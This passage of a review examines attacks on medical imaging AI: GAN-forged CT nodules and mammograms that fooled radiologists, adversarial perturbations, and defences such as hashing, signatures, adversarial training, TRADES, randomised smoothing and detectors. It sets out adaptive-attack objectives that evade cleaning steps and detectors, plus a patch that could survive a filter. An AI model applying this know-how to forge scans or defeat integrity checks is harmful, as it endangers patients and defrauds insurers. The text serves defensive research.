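Mirsky and colleagues built software that adds lung nodules to CT scans or removes them. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. The software cuts out a small cube of the scan, generates new tissue for its centre to fit the surrounding anatomy, and puts the cube back. Using scans from a free public collection, the researchers trained one version on nodules at least 10 millimetres wide, which may be cancerous, and the other on harmless ones under 3 millimetres.

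Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. Thirty scans had nodules added, 30 had nodules removed, and 20 were unaltered, 10 of them from patients with cancer. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases with added nodules, and judged that a third of these needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. According to the study's summary, they called 94% of the patients with removed nodules healthy, but its patient-by-patient results give 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the unaltered scans.

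The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, and only one mentioned anything odd, a patch of noise where a nodule had been. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that people searching for large nodules can overlook other things in plain view.

Warning the radiologists about the attack helped only partly. They then read 20 more scans, ten of them altered, and still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added nodules and 87% of those with removed ones. Each figure comes from just 15 readings, so the percentages are uncertain.

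When the researchers crudely pasted ready-made nodules into ten scans, one of the same radiologists identified all ten as fake, mainly because the edges and noise did not match the surrounding tissue. But that radiologist also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

Detection was probably harder in the experiment than it would be in a clinic, where a radiologist can often compare a scan with an older one or with other test results. A large tumour that was absent a month earlier might lead to a repeat scan, which the attacker would also have to alter. An attacker who removes a tumour may be less likely to be caught, since nobody has a reason to repeat a healthy-looking scan.

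### Altered mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a similar experiment on breast X-rays. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained one model to detect cancer and two more networks to alter images by inserting or removing cancerous-looking tissue.

The diagnostic model had an AUROC of 0.82 on unaltered test images and classified 363 of 438 correctly. Altering those 363 images changed the model's classification of 251 of them (69.1%). The classification changed for 42 of the 44 images altered to remove signs of cancer and for 209 of the 319 altered to add them.

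Five breast radiologists then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. Next they studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two. Finally they judged 440 new images. The table gives the share they identified correctly before and after this training:

| Years in breast imaging | Altered, before | Altered, after | Real, before | Real, after |
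|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly benefited from the training. The one with 13 years caught more altered images but also called more real ones fake. The least experienced radiologist became more likely to call a real image fake than to call an altered one fake.

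Even the best of these results would be of little use in a clinic, where altered images would be rare. The radiologist with seven years' experience caught 71% of altered images before the training and wrongly rejected 6% of real ones. Among 10,000 images with one altered, that radiologist would raise about 600 false alarms and still have a 29% chance of missing the altered image. Detection might be worse in ordinary work, because these radiologists knew they were looking for fakes, or better, because they saw the images at reduced resolution. They did not make diagnoses, so the study does not show how often a forgery would have misled them.

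### Visible changes and invisible ones

Both experiments changed the visible content of the images, whereas the attacks in the previous two sections leave the anatomy looking the same and exploit the model's sensitivity to tiny changes. If an attacker convincingly paints a tumour into a scan, a model that detects a tumour has classified those pixels correctly. Zhou and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they scored the altered images by the diagnosis they had tried to depict, the model's AUROC was 0.94, higher than on real images. Worst-case accuracy covers only perturbations that leave the correct diagnosis unchanged, so it does not measure how a model handles such forgeries, and making the model more robust would not stop them.

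A clinician is unlikely to see an imperceptible perturbation but may notice its effect. If the model reports no tumour and the scan plainly shows one, a radiologist who checks the scan can overrule the model. Zhou and colleagues think that experts may easily catch attacks of this kind. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the Italian radiologist Renato Cuocolo advised radiologists to verify a model's findings against the raw pixels, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. This would work well against invisible perturbations but poorly against forgeries like those of Mirsky and colleagues, because the forger has changed what the raw pixels show.

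The safeguard also depends on somebody looking at the image. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first diagnostic system that works without a specialist to interpret its result. An insurer's software might approve thousands of claims before anyone audited one. Invisible perturbations are most dangerous in settings like these. They could also do harm where a model sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans, because a false "normal" could delay an urgent case even if the radiologist then reads it correctly.

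### Easier ways to do harm

An intruder who can change pixels can also delete scans, swap two patients' images or encrypt the whole archive, and none of this takes knowledge of machine learning. Ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, already does great damage. Behrends (2026), in *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection*, describes how criminals infected a computer in Ireland's public health service in March 2021, after someone clicked on a fraudulent email. The software spread unnoticed for several weeks before encrypting data across the network, and recovery took months. In the United States, the FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks on health care organisations in 2025, according to Healthcare in Europe. Ransomware is a proven way for criminals to make money, so a hospital with a limited security budget has good reason to deal with it first.

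Subtle changes have some advantages for an attacker. A radiologist who compares a swapped scan with the patient's earlier scans may notice that it shows somebody else's body, whereas an altered scan keeps the patient's own anatomy. Staff would notice encryption as soon as they tried to open a file, but a small alteration could stay in the archive unnoticed for years. MedicalExpo's *Do No Harm* (2026) reports Cuocolo's suggestion that future extortionists might corrupt a few images and charge the hospital to learn which ones it could trust.

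But these advantages mostly apply to forged content. An extortionist who wanted doctors to distrust the archive would gain little from perturbations that affected only one model and left every scan readable. An assassin would need to mislead the doctors as well as the software. So for intruders, the objection largely holds against invisible perturbations, but less so against visible forgeries.

This argument is much weaker for people who submit images legitimately. A clinic that wants an insurer's money has no reason to encrypt an archive, and it doesn't need to break into one because it controls the image from the start. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a clinic that turns to perturbations only after the insurer has blocked simpler fraud, which seems a realistic order of events.

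Such a clinic would still need to know the insurer's model or build a substitute, and attacks through substitutes have had very uneven success. It would also have to pass an audit, and a dermatologist who saw an obviously benign mole would question the operation. Finlayson and colleagues point out that doctors often can't say for certain whether a photograph shows a cancerous mole, so a clinic could push only the doubtful cases towards "malignant" and give an auditor little to object to.

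### Hashing an image at capture

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit code for a file of any size. Changing one pixel by one brightness level produces a completely different code, and the method is designed to make it infeasible to find another file with the same code.

Finlayson and colleagues propose that hospitals compute a hash of each image at capture and store the hash securely. Software computes the hash again before a model analyses the image, or later during an investigation, and compares the two. A mismatch shows that the file has changed. The check detects an added tumour and a perturbation of one brightness level equally well, because it doesn't depend on how visible the change is. It also needs no information about the model or the attack.

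A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the software computed the first hash. A dermatologist can still choose a misleading angle or put a sticker on the skin before taking the photo. If a clinic computes the hashes on its own computers, it can also alter an image before hashing it. Hashing is therefore weakest against clinics, which may have the best reason to use invisible perturbations. An insurer could address this by requiring a camera that computes the hash internally, but it would then have to trust the camera.

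Hashing has other gaps. If the hash covers only the pixels, somebody could attach a genuine scan to the wrong patient without changing the hash. An attacker who can replace both the image and the stored hash can make them match. The check also can't detect a false result that someone inserts after the model has run. And it can't restore an altered file, so the hospital would need a backup.

Routine compression or resizing changes an image's hash just as tampering does, so hospitals would have to check the original before any processing and then record each permitted step with a new hash. Cuocolo recommends this kind of record, called a chain of custody. If the software checks an image and then shrinks it for the model, an attacker could still tamper with it between those two steps.

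A digital signature makes it possible to detect a replaced hash. The scanner signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but an attacker without the secret key can't produce a valid signature. Mirsky and colleagues consider this the best way to detect tampering. DICOM already has a place for signatures, and some PACS suppliers offer them. Hospitals would also need to make sure that their viewing software checks the signatures.

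Watermarking, an alternative, hides a signal in the image itself. Tampering damages the signal, and the damage can show which area changed, which an ordinary hash of the whole file cannot do. But a watermark alters the pixels slightly, which may interfere with diagnosis, and Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used one. According to Behrends, Cuocolo warns that watermarking also adds cost and delay, which matters when a patient needs a quick diagnosis.

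### What the American College of Radiology and SIIM recommend

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, has issued two relevant documents with SIIM. *Protecting Radiology Data and Devices Against Cybersecurity Threats* (Chen, Desjardins and colleagues, 2025) is a white paper on security. The other document covers the use of AI in imaging, and the ACR's council approved it at the 2026 annual meeting (ACR, 2026).

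The white paper recommends several layers of protection, so that one failure does not expose the whole system. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* lists encryption, backups, firewalls, regular updates and disabling unused network ports. The white paper also advises departments to form response teams and rehearse for an attack. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity* reports that it describes staff training as central to security, because most successful attacks exploit human behaviour. It also recommends monitoring AI systems for adversarial threats.

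The 2026 document is more specific about models. The text that went to the council, the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, asks departments to encrypt data in storage and in transit, limit access to approved devices and users, and, where feasible, require a second proof of identity at login. Departments should log the data that AI systems access, in a form that auditors can inspect. They should also plan how to work without a model and decide who has the authority to switch it off.

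Encryption in transit would have addressed the weakness that Mirsky and colleagues found beside the CT scanner, and access logs could help investigators identify who had opened an altered file. But the 2026 document does not recommend that hospitals hash or sign images, or test models on adversarial examples. A department could follow all of its security advice and still have no routine way to tell whether the image a model received was the one the scanner produced. The advice is also meant for departments that use AI on their own patients' images, so it offers little protection to an insurer or a trial sponsor that receives images from someone else.

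## Can the gap be closed, and what does it cost?

Developers can close part of the robustness gap by training a model on adversarial examples. In medical experiments, this often raises the measured worst-case accuracy from about zero to between 20% and 70%, and it usually lowers clean accuracy by 2 to 13 points. Mathematical guarantees of robustness exist, but on full-size images they cover only tiny changes. Detectors and filters often seem effective at first but fail against attacks designed to evade them.

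### Training on the attacks

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after an attack. Mądry and colleagues write this as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ with norm at most ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, and the other symbols are as before. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the developer solves the minimisation outside. In practice the software takes a batch of training images, runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels. It computes new perturbations for each batch, because the old ones may no longer work on the new weights.

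If the loss in the brackets were close to zero for an image, no perturbation within the budget could fool the model on that image. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so adversarial training gives no such guarantee. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks have to be considerably larger than ordinary ones. A decision boundary that leaves a margin around every training image has a more complicated shape than one that only separates the classes. Their best networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

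Each PGD step needs another pass through the network, so training takes longer. According to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, training with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as long as ordinary training. Dong and colleagues measured a smaller increase for a retinal classifier, from 16 to 54 seconds for each pass through the training set. Their 100 passes would have taken about an hour and a half on one graphics card. Few developers of medical devices would find that prohibitive, and the loss of accuracy is a more serious drawback than the longer training time.

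### TRADES and the reasons for the trade-off

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a model's errors under attack into two parts:

worst-case error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. It equals the robustness gap. The method that Zhang and colleagues built on this division, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss. A common version is

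loss = L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where f(x) is the model's list of probabilities for image x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The first term penalises mistakes on clean images. The other penalises instability, whether or not the answer is right, and β sets its weight.

Suppose a model gives a diseased image a 90% probability of disease and an attack lowers this to 60%. The clean term of the loss is then 0.11 and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.23. With β = 5, the divergence adds 1.13 to the loss, about ten times as much as the clean term. Training will therefore mostly make the prediction more stable, even if that reduces accuracy somewhat. With a very large β, the easiest solution is to give every patient the same probability of disease, which is stable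 under attack but can't distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones.

Zhang and colleagues use a toy example to show that clean accuracy and worst-case accuracy can conflict. Each image is a single number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between healthy and diseased in bands of width ε. A classifier that labels every clean image correctly has a worst-case accuracy of 0%, because an attacker who can shift each number by up to ε can always move it into a neighbouring band. A classifier that always answers "diseased" is right half the time, with or without an attack. No classifier can have both 100% clean accuracy and 50% worst-case accuracy.

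But in this example, moving a number into the next band also changes its correct label, so the change isn't a perturbation as defined at the start. This happens when a tester chooses too large a perturbation budget for the task. A budget large enough to erase a small lesion could cause the same problem in medicine.

Non-robust features explain the trade-off at smaller budgets. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists them among the main explanations because they help on clean images, but adversarial training teaches the model not to use them. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, doing without them lowered clean balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* also reports that extra unlabelled images can improve clean and worst-case accuracy together. This could suit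 hospitals, which have many more scans than expert labels.

### Results on retinal, skin and chest images

Dong and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training on retinal photographs and skin lesions. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255:

| Task and network | Ordinary training | PGD adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 2 classes, ResNet-18 | 71.3% / 0.0% | 58.8% / 42.1% | 62.1% / 25.4% |
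| Retina, 4 classes, ResNet-18 | 50.0% / 0.0% | 46.7% / 28.3% | 44.6% / 12.5% |
| Retina, 4 classes, Wide-ResNet | 63.7% / 0.0% | 57.9% / 41.5% | 58.5% / 42.8% |
| Skin, 2 classes, ResNet-18 | 64.9% / 1.6% | 61.2% / 34.8% | 62.3% / 18.9% |
| Skin, 3 classes, ResNet-18 | 60.0% / 0.1% | 52.0% / 20.9% | 52.9% / 12.7% |
| Skin, 3 classes, Wide-ResNet | 69.6% / 0.0% | 62.4% / 31.8% | 63.1% / 32.3% |

Clean accuracy fell in every case by 3 to 13 points, and a gap of 16 to 43 points remained between clean and worst-case accuracy. The perturbations allowed were large for medical images. When they were limited to 1/255, the two-class retinal model trained with PGD kept 57.5% accuracy, almost the same as its clean accuracy.

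These models were weak to begin with, perhaps because the retinal training set had only 960 images. After adversarial training, the two-class retinal model was right 58.8% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A variant called MART, which gives more weight to images the model gets wrong, had the smallest gap on this task, with 55.0% accuracy on clean images and 49.2% under attack. A model that gave nearly every patient the same answer could produce similar figures. Dong and colleagues do not report sensitivity or specificity for these models, so readers can't rule this out.

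The larger network helped a great deal, as Mądry and colleagues' findings suggest it would. On four-class retinal images, the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet was more accurate on clean images than the undefended ResNet-18. Rodriguez and colleagues recommend choosing the smallest adequate network, but their advice is for developers who do not use adversarial training.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. For the Wide-ResNet on retinal images, PGD training costs 5.8 points on each clean image and gains 41.5 points on each attacked one. If p is the share of images that somebody attacks, the two models make equally many errors when

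5.8 × (1 − p) = 41.5 × p, so p ≈ 12%

When fewer than about one image in eight is attacked, the defended model makes more mistakes overall than the undefended one. A hospital that has never seen an attack would therefore make more mistakes with the defended model. An insurer that receives images from clinics with a motive to cheat might accept the extra mistakes even below that rate, because a dishonest clinic would choose the errors that cost the insurer most.

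Chest X-rays are an exception to the trade-off. Dong and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 images to recognise 14 diseases. Adversarial training at ε = 4/255 raised the clean AUROC from 0.710 to 0.736. They suggest that chest X-rays are so similar to one another that small perturbations act as useful extra training images. This benefit might shrink with the full collection of 112,120 images. The AUROC under PGD at 4/255 rose from 0.140 to 0.517, a large improvement but still no better than guessing.

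Researchers have tried to improve robustness with less loss of clean accuracy. Dong and colleagues describe a medical method that adjusts the size of the perturbation allowed for each training image, so that overly strong attacks do not distort the decision boundary. Another method adds dual batch normalisation to adversarial training, and reportedly improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. It keeps separate averages for clean and attacked images, which might help with the fault suspected in Neethunath and colleagues' networks.

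Large gaps also remain on everyday photographs, where researchers have worked on the problem longest. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), a ResNet-18 trained on both clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images had about 92% accuracy on clean images and 43% under attacks of strength 8/255.

### A CT study that found no loss

Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, report much better results. Their model imitates people judging CT image quality, so that hospitals can find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a usable picture. It does not diagnose patients. The 30,000 images show a plastic test object, some with a faint cylinder 3 to 7 millimetres wide inside it. The model gives a confidence score from 0 to 3 that a cylinder is present, and marks its location.

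Balli and colleagues used FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change to an image that alters the model's answer. This second attack changed the grade on 52% of images before adversarial training and 7% afterwards, or 13% when the training also covered attacks on the location. The model's ability to find and locate the cylinders, measured against human readers, did not change significantly.

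The narrow task may partly explain why accuracy held up. All the images show the same object in the same scanner, so the model may not need many fragile patterns to do well. This can't be the whole explanation, since Dong and colleagues saw no drop in accuracy on chest X-rays with 14 diseases. The training method probably mattered too. Balli and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss for each task they defended, whereas standard PGD training uses only attacked images.

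The low success rates are less convincing. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change the image, so a thorough search should nearly always succeed. A success rate of 52% against an undefended model suggests that the search often failed for technical reasons. One possible cause is that the model outputs a single number, which Balli and colleagues had to convert into four grades before running the attack. The 7% may therefore mean that the search became harder while many adversarial examples remained.

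FGSM, usually the weaker attack, did find adversarial examples. Its success rate on the defended model was almost zero for changes below 0.01 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale (about 2.5 levels out of 255), but it peaked at about 60% near 0.1. Balli and colleagues did not try PGD or AutoAttack. A multi-step attack would be especially useful because they seem to have generated their training examples with a single gradient step, an approach with known weaknesses. Their study is good evidence that adversarial training need not harm performance on a narrow task, but weak evidence of how robust the model became.

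They also tried a simpler defence, repeatedly retraining the model on adversarial examples made against its previous version. This did not make the model more robust, which supports making new examples throughout training.

### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a proof of robustness instead of a test result. The software adds different Gaussian noise to each of many copies of an image and classifies them all with an ordinary model, called the base model. The most common answer becomes the diagnosis. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this the strongest certification method available.

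The vote is stable because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (2024) gives the L2 distance within which the answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability that the base model gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p_B is the same for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes

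R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale and 99% of noisy copies get the answer "diseased". In the worst case, all the noise that produces the answer "healthy" lies in a single direction, beyond a boundary 2.33 standard deviations away. An attacker would have to move the image that far to make the vote a tie:

R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

Now take the colour image of 224 by 224 pixels from the linear example, with its 150,528 inputs. If an attacker changes every input by one brightness level, the L2 size of the change is

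√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52

The certificate doesn't cover this change, although no doctor could see it. It would cover a one-level change to about 22,000 of the inputs, or 15%. An attack outside the radius may fail, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

A developer could increase σ to 0.65, which would raise the radius to 1.52 if 99% of copies still agreed. But noise that strong would hide most findings, and far fewer copies would agree. Reaching the same radius with σ at 0.25 would require fewer than one copy in a billion to get a different answer. To establish that with 95% confidence, the software would have to classify about five billion copies of each image without any disagreement.

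Even the smaller certificate needs many copies, because p_A is not known exactly and the calculation has to use a cautious lower estimate from the sample. *Position* (2025) describes this step in its argument that certified robustness does not yet imply security. If 300 copies all get the same label, that is enough to support a p_A of at least 99%, by the arithmetic used earlier for probabilistic robustness. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* calls slow prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

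Smoothing also lowers accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly unless developers have trained the base model on noisy images. With σ = 0.25, the typical noise in each pixel is 64 brightness levels, which may hide a faint nodule even from a model trained on such images. MedRDF, a related medical method in Dong and colleagues' survey, removes the noise from each copy before the vote and works with an existing model without retraining.

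A certificate of this kind covers only the diagnosis. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, point out that a model's answer can stay correct while its confidence becomes badly wrong, which matters when doctors act on the probability. They propose a bound on the gap between confidence and accuracy under attack, and tested it on 11 MedMNIST tasks. The bound is not a strict proof, because it assumes that the slope at the original image holds throughout the budget. With vision transformers, it held for about 90% to 99% of confidence groups on eight tasks with matching training and test data. Their L2 budget was 0.1, about a fifteenth of the one-level change in the example above.

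### Detecting or cleaning altered images

A detector tries to reject altered images before they reach the diagnostic model, which is left unchanged. Ma and colleagues' detectors were nearly perfect on medical images, but only against attacks that were not designed to evade them. Input cleaning instead tries to remove the perturbation, for example by compressing the image or passing it through a second network. Dong and colleagues warn that cleaning is riskier for medical images than for photographs, because it can erase a small finding along with the perturbation.

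In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) used an autoencoder to clean attacked chest X-rays of children. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a smaller representation and rebuilds it, which tends to discard fine noise. They trained theirs on 3,000 clean images, then used it to rebuild images they had already attacked with FGSM and PGD. PGD had lowered the classifiers' accuracy by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it by up to 16%. Most of the damage remained, even though the attack didn't take the autoencoder into account.

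An adaptive attack does take the defence into account. With a cleaning step c, the attacker treats cleaning and diagnosis as one long network and maximises

L( f(c(x + δ)), y )

The gradient through both the cleaning step and the model shows which perturbations will still mislead the model after cleaning. Some cleaning steps, such as the rounding in JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. The attacker can compute their output normally but calculate the gradient as if they left the image unchanged. This works because a cleaned image closely resembles the original. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

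Against a detector D, which gives higher scores to images that look altered, the attacker can maximise

L( f(x + δ), y ) − w × D(x + δ)

where w sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding detection. The search then favours perturbations that fool the model without triggering the alarm. Ashraf and colleagues describe a published attack on X-rays and retinal photographs that does something similar: it hides the unusual internal values that detectors look for.

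Many defences failed under such attacks because, like the published defence with vanishing gradients, they had only made adversarial examples harder to find. Fillioux and colleagues write that empirical defences are "frequently broken by stronger attacks". Zhang and colleagues report that their defence, TRADES, kept about 57% accuracy under white-box attack, compared with at most about 47% for the defences in one earlier review.

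Adversarial training has held up better because it changes the model itself, so ordinary PGD already attacks the complete defence. Dong and colleagues want benchmarks for detectors and cleaning to include attacks tailored to each defence. Attacks on the undefended model measure only what happens when the attacker doesn't know the defence exists.

### Filtering out patches

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) addresses adversarial patches, the small visible pictures that reduced Finlayson and colleagues' models to near-zero accuracy. Its filter replaces each pixel with a kind of median of its neighbours, weighted towards those that are close and similar in colour. A vision transformer then classifies many copies of the image, each showing only part of it, and the most common label becomes the final classification. A patch can affect only the copies in which it appears.

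On ImageNet photographs, Filtered-ViT had 79.8% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under attack with four patches, each covering 1% of the image. A similar system without the filter had 63.3% clean accuracy and 31.2% under attack. The clean figures are puzzling because they fall as the number of patches rises, from 85.1% with one patch to 79.8% with four, even though clean images contain no patches.

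The medical evidence consists of two images with natural faults rather than adversarial attacks. An ordinary vision transformer mistook a pacemaker on a chest X-ray for a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. On a brain MRI, the ordinary model mistook a harmless artefact for small bleeds in 85% of trials, compared with 58% for Filtered-ViT. Two images are too few to establish how the system would perform in a clinic.

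Khanal and colleagues do not describe an attack adapted to the filter, but one seems feasible. A patch covering 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is about 22 pixels wide, while the filter's windows are at most 7 pixels wide. Near the middle of the patch, each window contains only the attacker's pixels, so the median is taken from those pixels alone. An attacker could compute a patch of smooth blocks that survive the filter.

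### Does robustness to attack help with ordinary faults?

Adversarial training helps with some ordinary image faults but not others. Averaged over the many kinds of corruption in MedMNIST-C, adversarially trained networks beat ordinary ones on four of five datasets. But *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested changes in contrast alone and found that models with only adversarial training remained sensitive to them.

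The size of the change may explain this. If a technician raises the contrast by 20% around mid-grey, a pixel with a brightness of 0.90 moves to 0.98, or about 20 brightness levels. Adversarial training with a budget of four levels never includes a change that large. It teaches the model to ignore faint patterns, which noise and blur destroy but a change in contrast only rescales.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, deals with such changes directly. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined it with adversarial training in a method called RTDA:

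loss = L( f(x + δ), y ) + λ × disagreement between f(x), f(g(x)) and f(x + δ)

Here g(x) is a copy of x with random ordinary changes, such as higher contrast, and λ sets the weight of the disagreement. The model learns to diagnose the attacked image correctly and to give similar probabilities for all three versions.

They compared RTDA with other methods on three tasks, training five models per method and attacking them with 20 steps of PGD:

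- On chest X-rays, every method that used adversarial examples kept its clean accuracy. Adversarial training alone was 3 to 5 points more accurate than RTDA under strong attacks, but RTDA coped much better with high contrast.
- On mammograms, RTDA was the most robust method up to a budget of 8 and kept its clean accuracy.
- On lung ultrasound, both adversarial training and RTDA lost clean accuracy. RTDA kept more than 70% accuracy at the largest budget, while an earlier combination of the same ingredients fell to about 30%.

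Even the undefended mammogram model stayed above 50% accuracy until the attack budget reached 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suggest that high-resolution images are harder to attack. If they measured the budget with the L2 norm, as their description implies, a simpler explanation is that these seemingly large budgets allow only small changes to each pixel. A change of size 5, spread evenly over 1,024 by 1,024 greyscale pixels, moves each one by only about 1.2 levels.

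RTDA's advantage on contrast also needs some caution, because the models had seen the same kind of contrast change in training. The experiment doesn't show how they would handle an unanticipated fault, and PGD was the only attack tested. The results do show that neither kind of training replaces the other. Models trained with augmentation alone handled the contrast changes well but were more vulnerable to attack.

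A developer whose main worry is poor images may therefore do better to simulate the expected faults in training, which avoids the extra computation needed to generate attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* compared adversarially trained networks only with networks trained without simulated faults, and notes that adding such faults could narrow the difference.

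## Are models that read both images and text more robust?

Models that read both images and text also lose accuracy under noise and attack, and words in the prompt or the image can change their diagnosis too. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes, but there is little evidence that they lose less accuracy when image quality drops. Newer models have resisted some attacks better than older ones. Most of the evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, so current models may behave differently.

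### Matching labels and answering questions

A vision-language model is a network that developers train on images together with text. BiomedCLIP, which learned from 15 million pictures and captions in biomedical articles, makes a diagnosis by matching. One part of the network turns the image into a list of numbers. Another does the same for each possible label, written as a phrase such as "a chest X-ray of pneumonia". The model chooses the label whose list is most similar to the image's. Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025), in *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, give the calculation:

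probability of label c = exp(s_c / τ) / (sum of exp(s_k / τ) over all labels k)

Here s_c is the cosine similarity between the image and label c, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction. The constant τ controls how much small differences count. If τ is 0.01 and the similarities are 0.30 for "pneumonia" and 0.27 for "normal", the model gives pneumonia a probability of 95%. A perturbation that swapped the two similarities would cut that probability to 5%. An attacker with the weights can search for such a perturbation using the same gradient methods as before.

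Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's medical model MedGemma, answer questions about an image. They process the image and question together and write the answer one piece of text at a time. Researchers often give the model several possible answers and count how often it picks the right one.

A single-task classifier takes only an image as input and can choose only among the diagnoses it learned. A vision-language model can take on a new task when someone types a new label or question. But the wording is also part of the input, so worst-case accuracy measured only over changes to pixels misses the failures that changes in wording can cause.

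### Corrupted images

Imam and colleagues built MediMeta-C, a benchmark that applies seven corruptions at five severities to five medical datasets. They also made RobustMedCLIP by adding a small set of weights to BiomedCLIP, about 1% of the total, and training these on a tenth of the clean training images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy on corrupted ones:

| Images | Possible labels | BiomedCLIP, clean | BiomedCLIP, corrupted | RobustMedCLIP, clean | RobustMedCLIP, corrupted |
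|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 8 | 8.6% | 8.3% | 80.1% | 42.7% |
| Mammograms | 2 | 46.9% | 48.6% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 3 | 37.5% | 38.0% | 60.9% | 50.8% |
| Retinal photographs | 2 | 20.9% | 21.0% | 79.4% | 71.6% |
| Retinal OCT | 4 | 20.7% | 22.1% | 67.7% | 48.2% |

BiomedCLIP's accuracy barely fell under corruption because it was already very low on clean images. On retinal photographs, it scored the same 20.94% on clean images and under five of the seven corruptions, which suggests that it gave nearly every image the same label. Always giving the other label would have scored 79.1%, about the same as RobustMedCLIP.

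RobustMedCLIP could do some of these tasks, but on those it lost 37 points for blood cells and 20 for OCT scans. Because their training usually lowered the corruption error, Imam and colleagues conclude that it improves robustness. But that error also depends on clean accuracy, and most of the improvement seems to come from higher clean accuracy.

BiomedCLIP did much better on other images, correctly classifying 76.0% of 200 chest X-rays, half of them normal, in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts* (Cheng, Ong and colleagues, 2025). Weak noise, which left the images readable, reduced this to 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing.

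Cheng and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.2 and MedGemma. Average accuracy on unaltered images was between 60% and 65% for brain MRI, OCT and chest X-rays, and weak artefacts caused relative drops of 3%, 9% and 10%, respectively. When the researchers distorted images too badly for anyone to make a diagnosis, the models flagged the poor quality in fewer than a fifth of cases on average. Some artefacts improved accuracy; cropping brain scans raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 13%, to 73.9%. Cropping adds no information, so this gain suggests instability rather than robustness.

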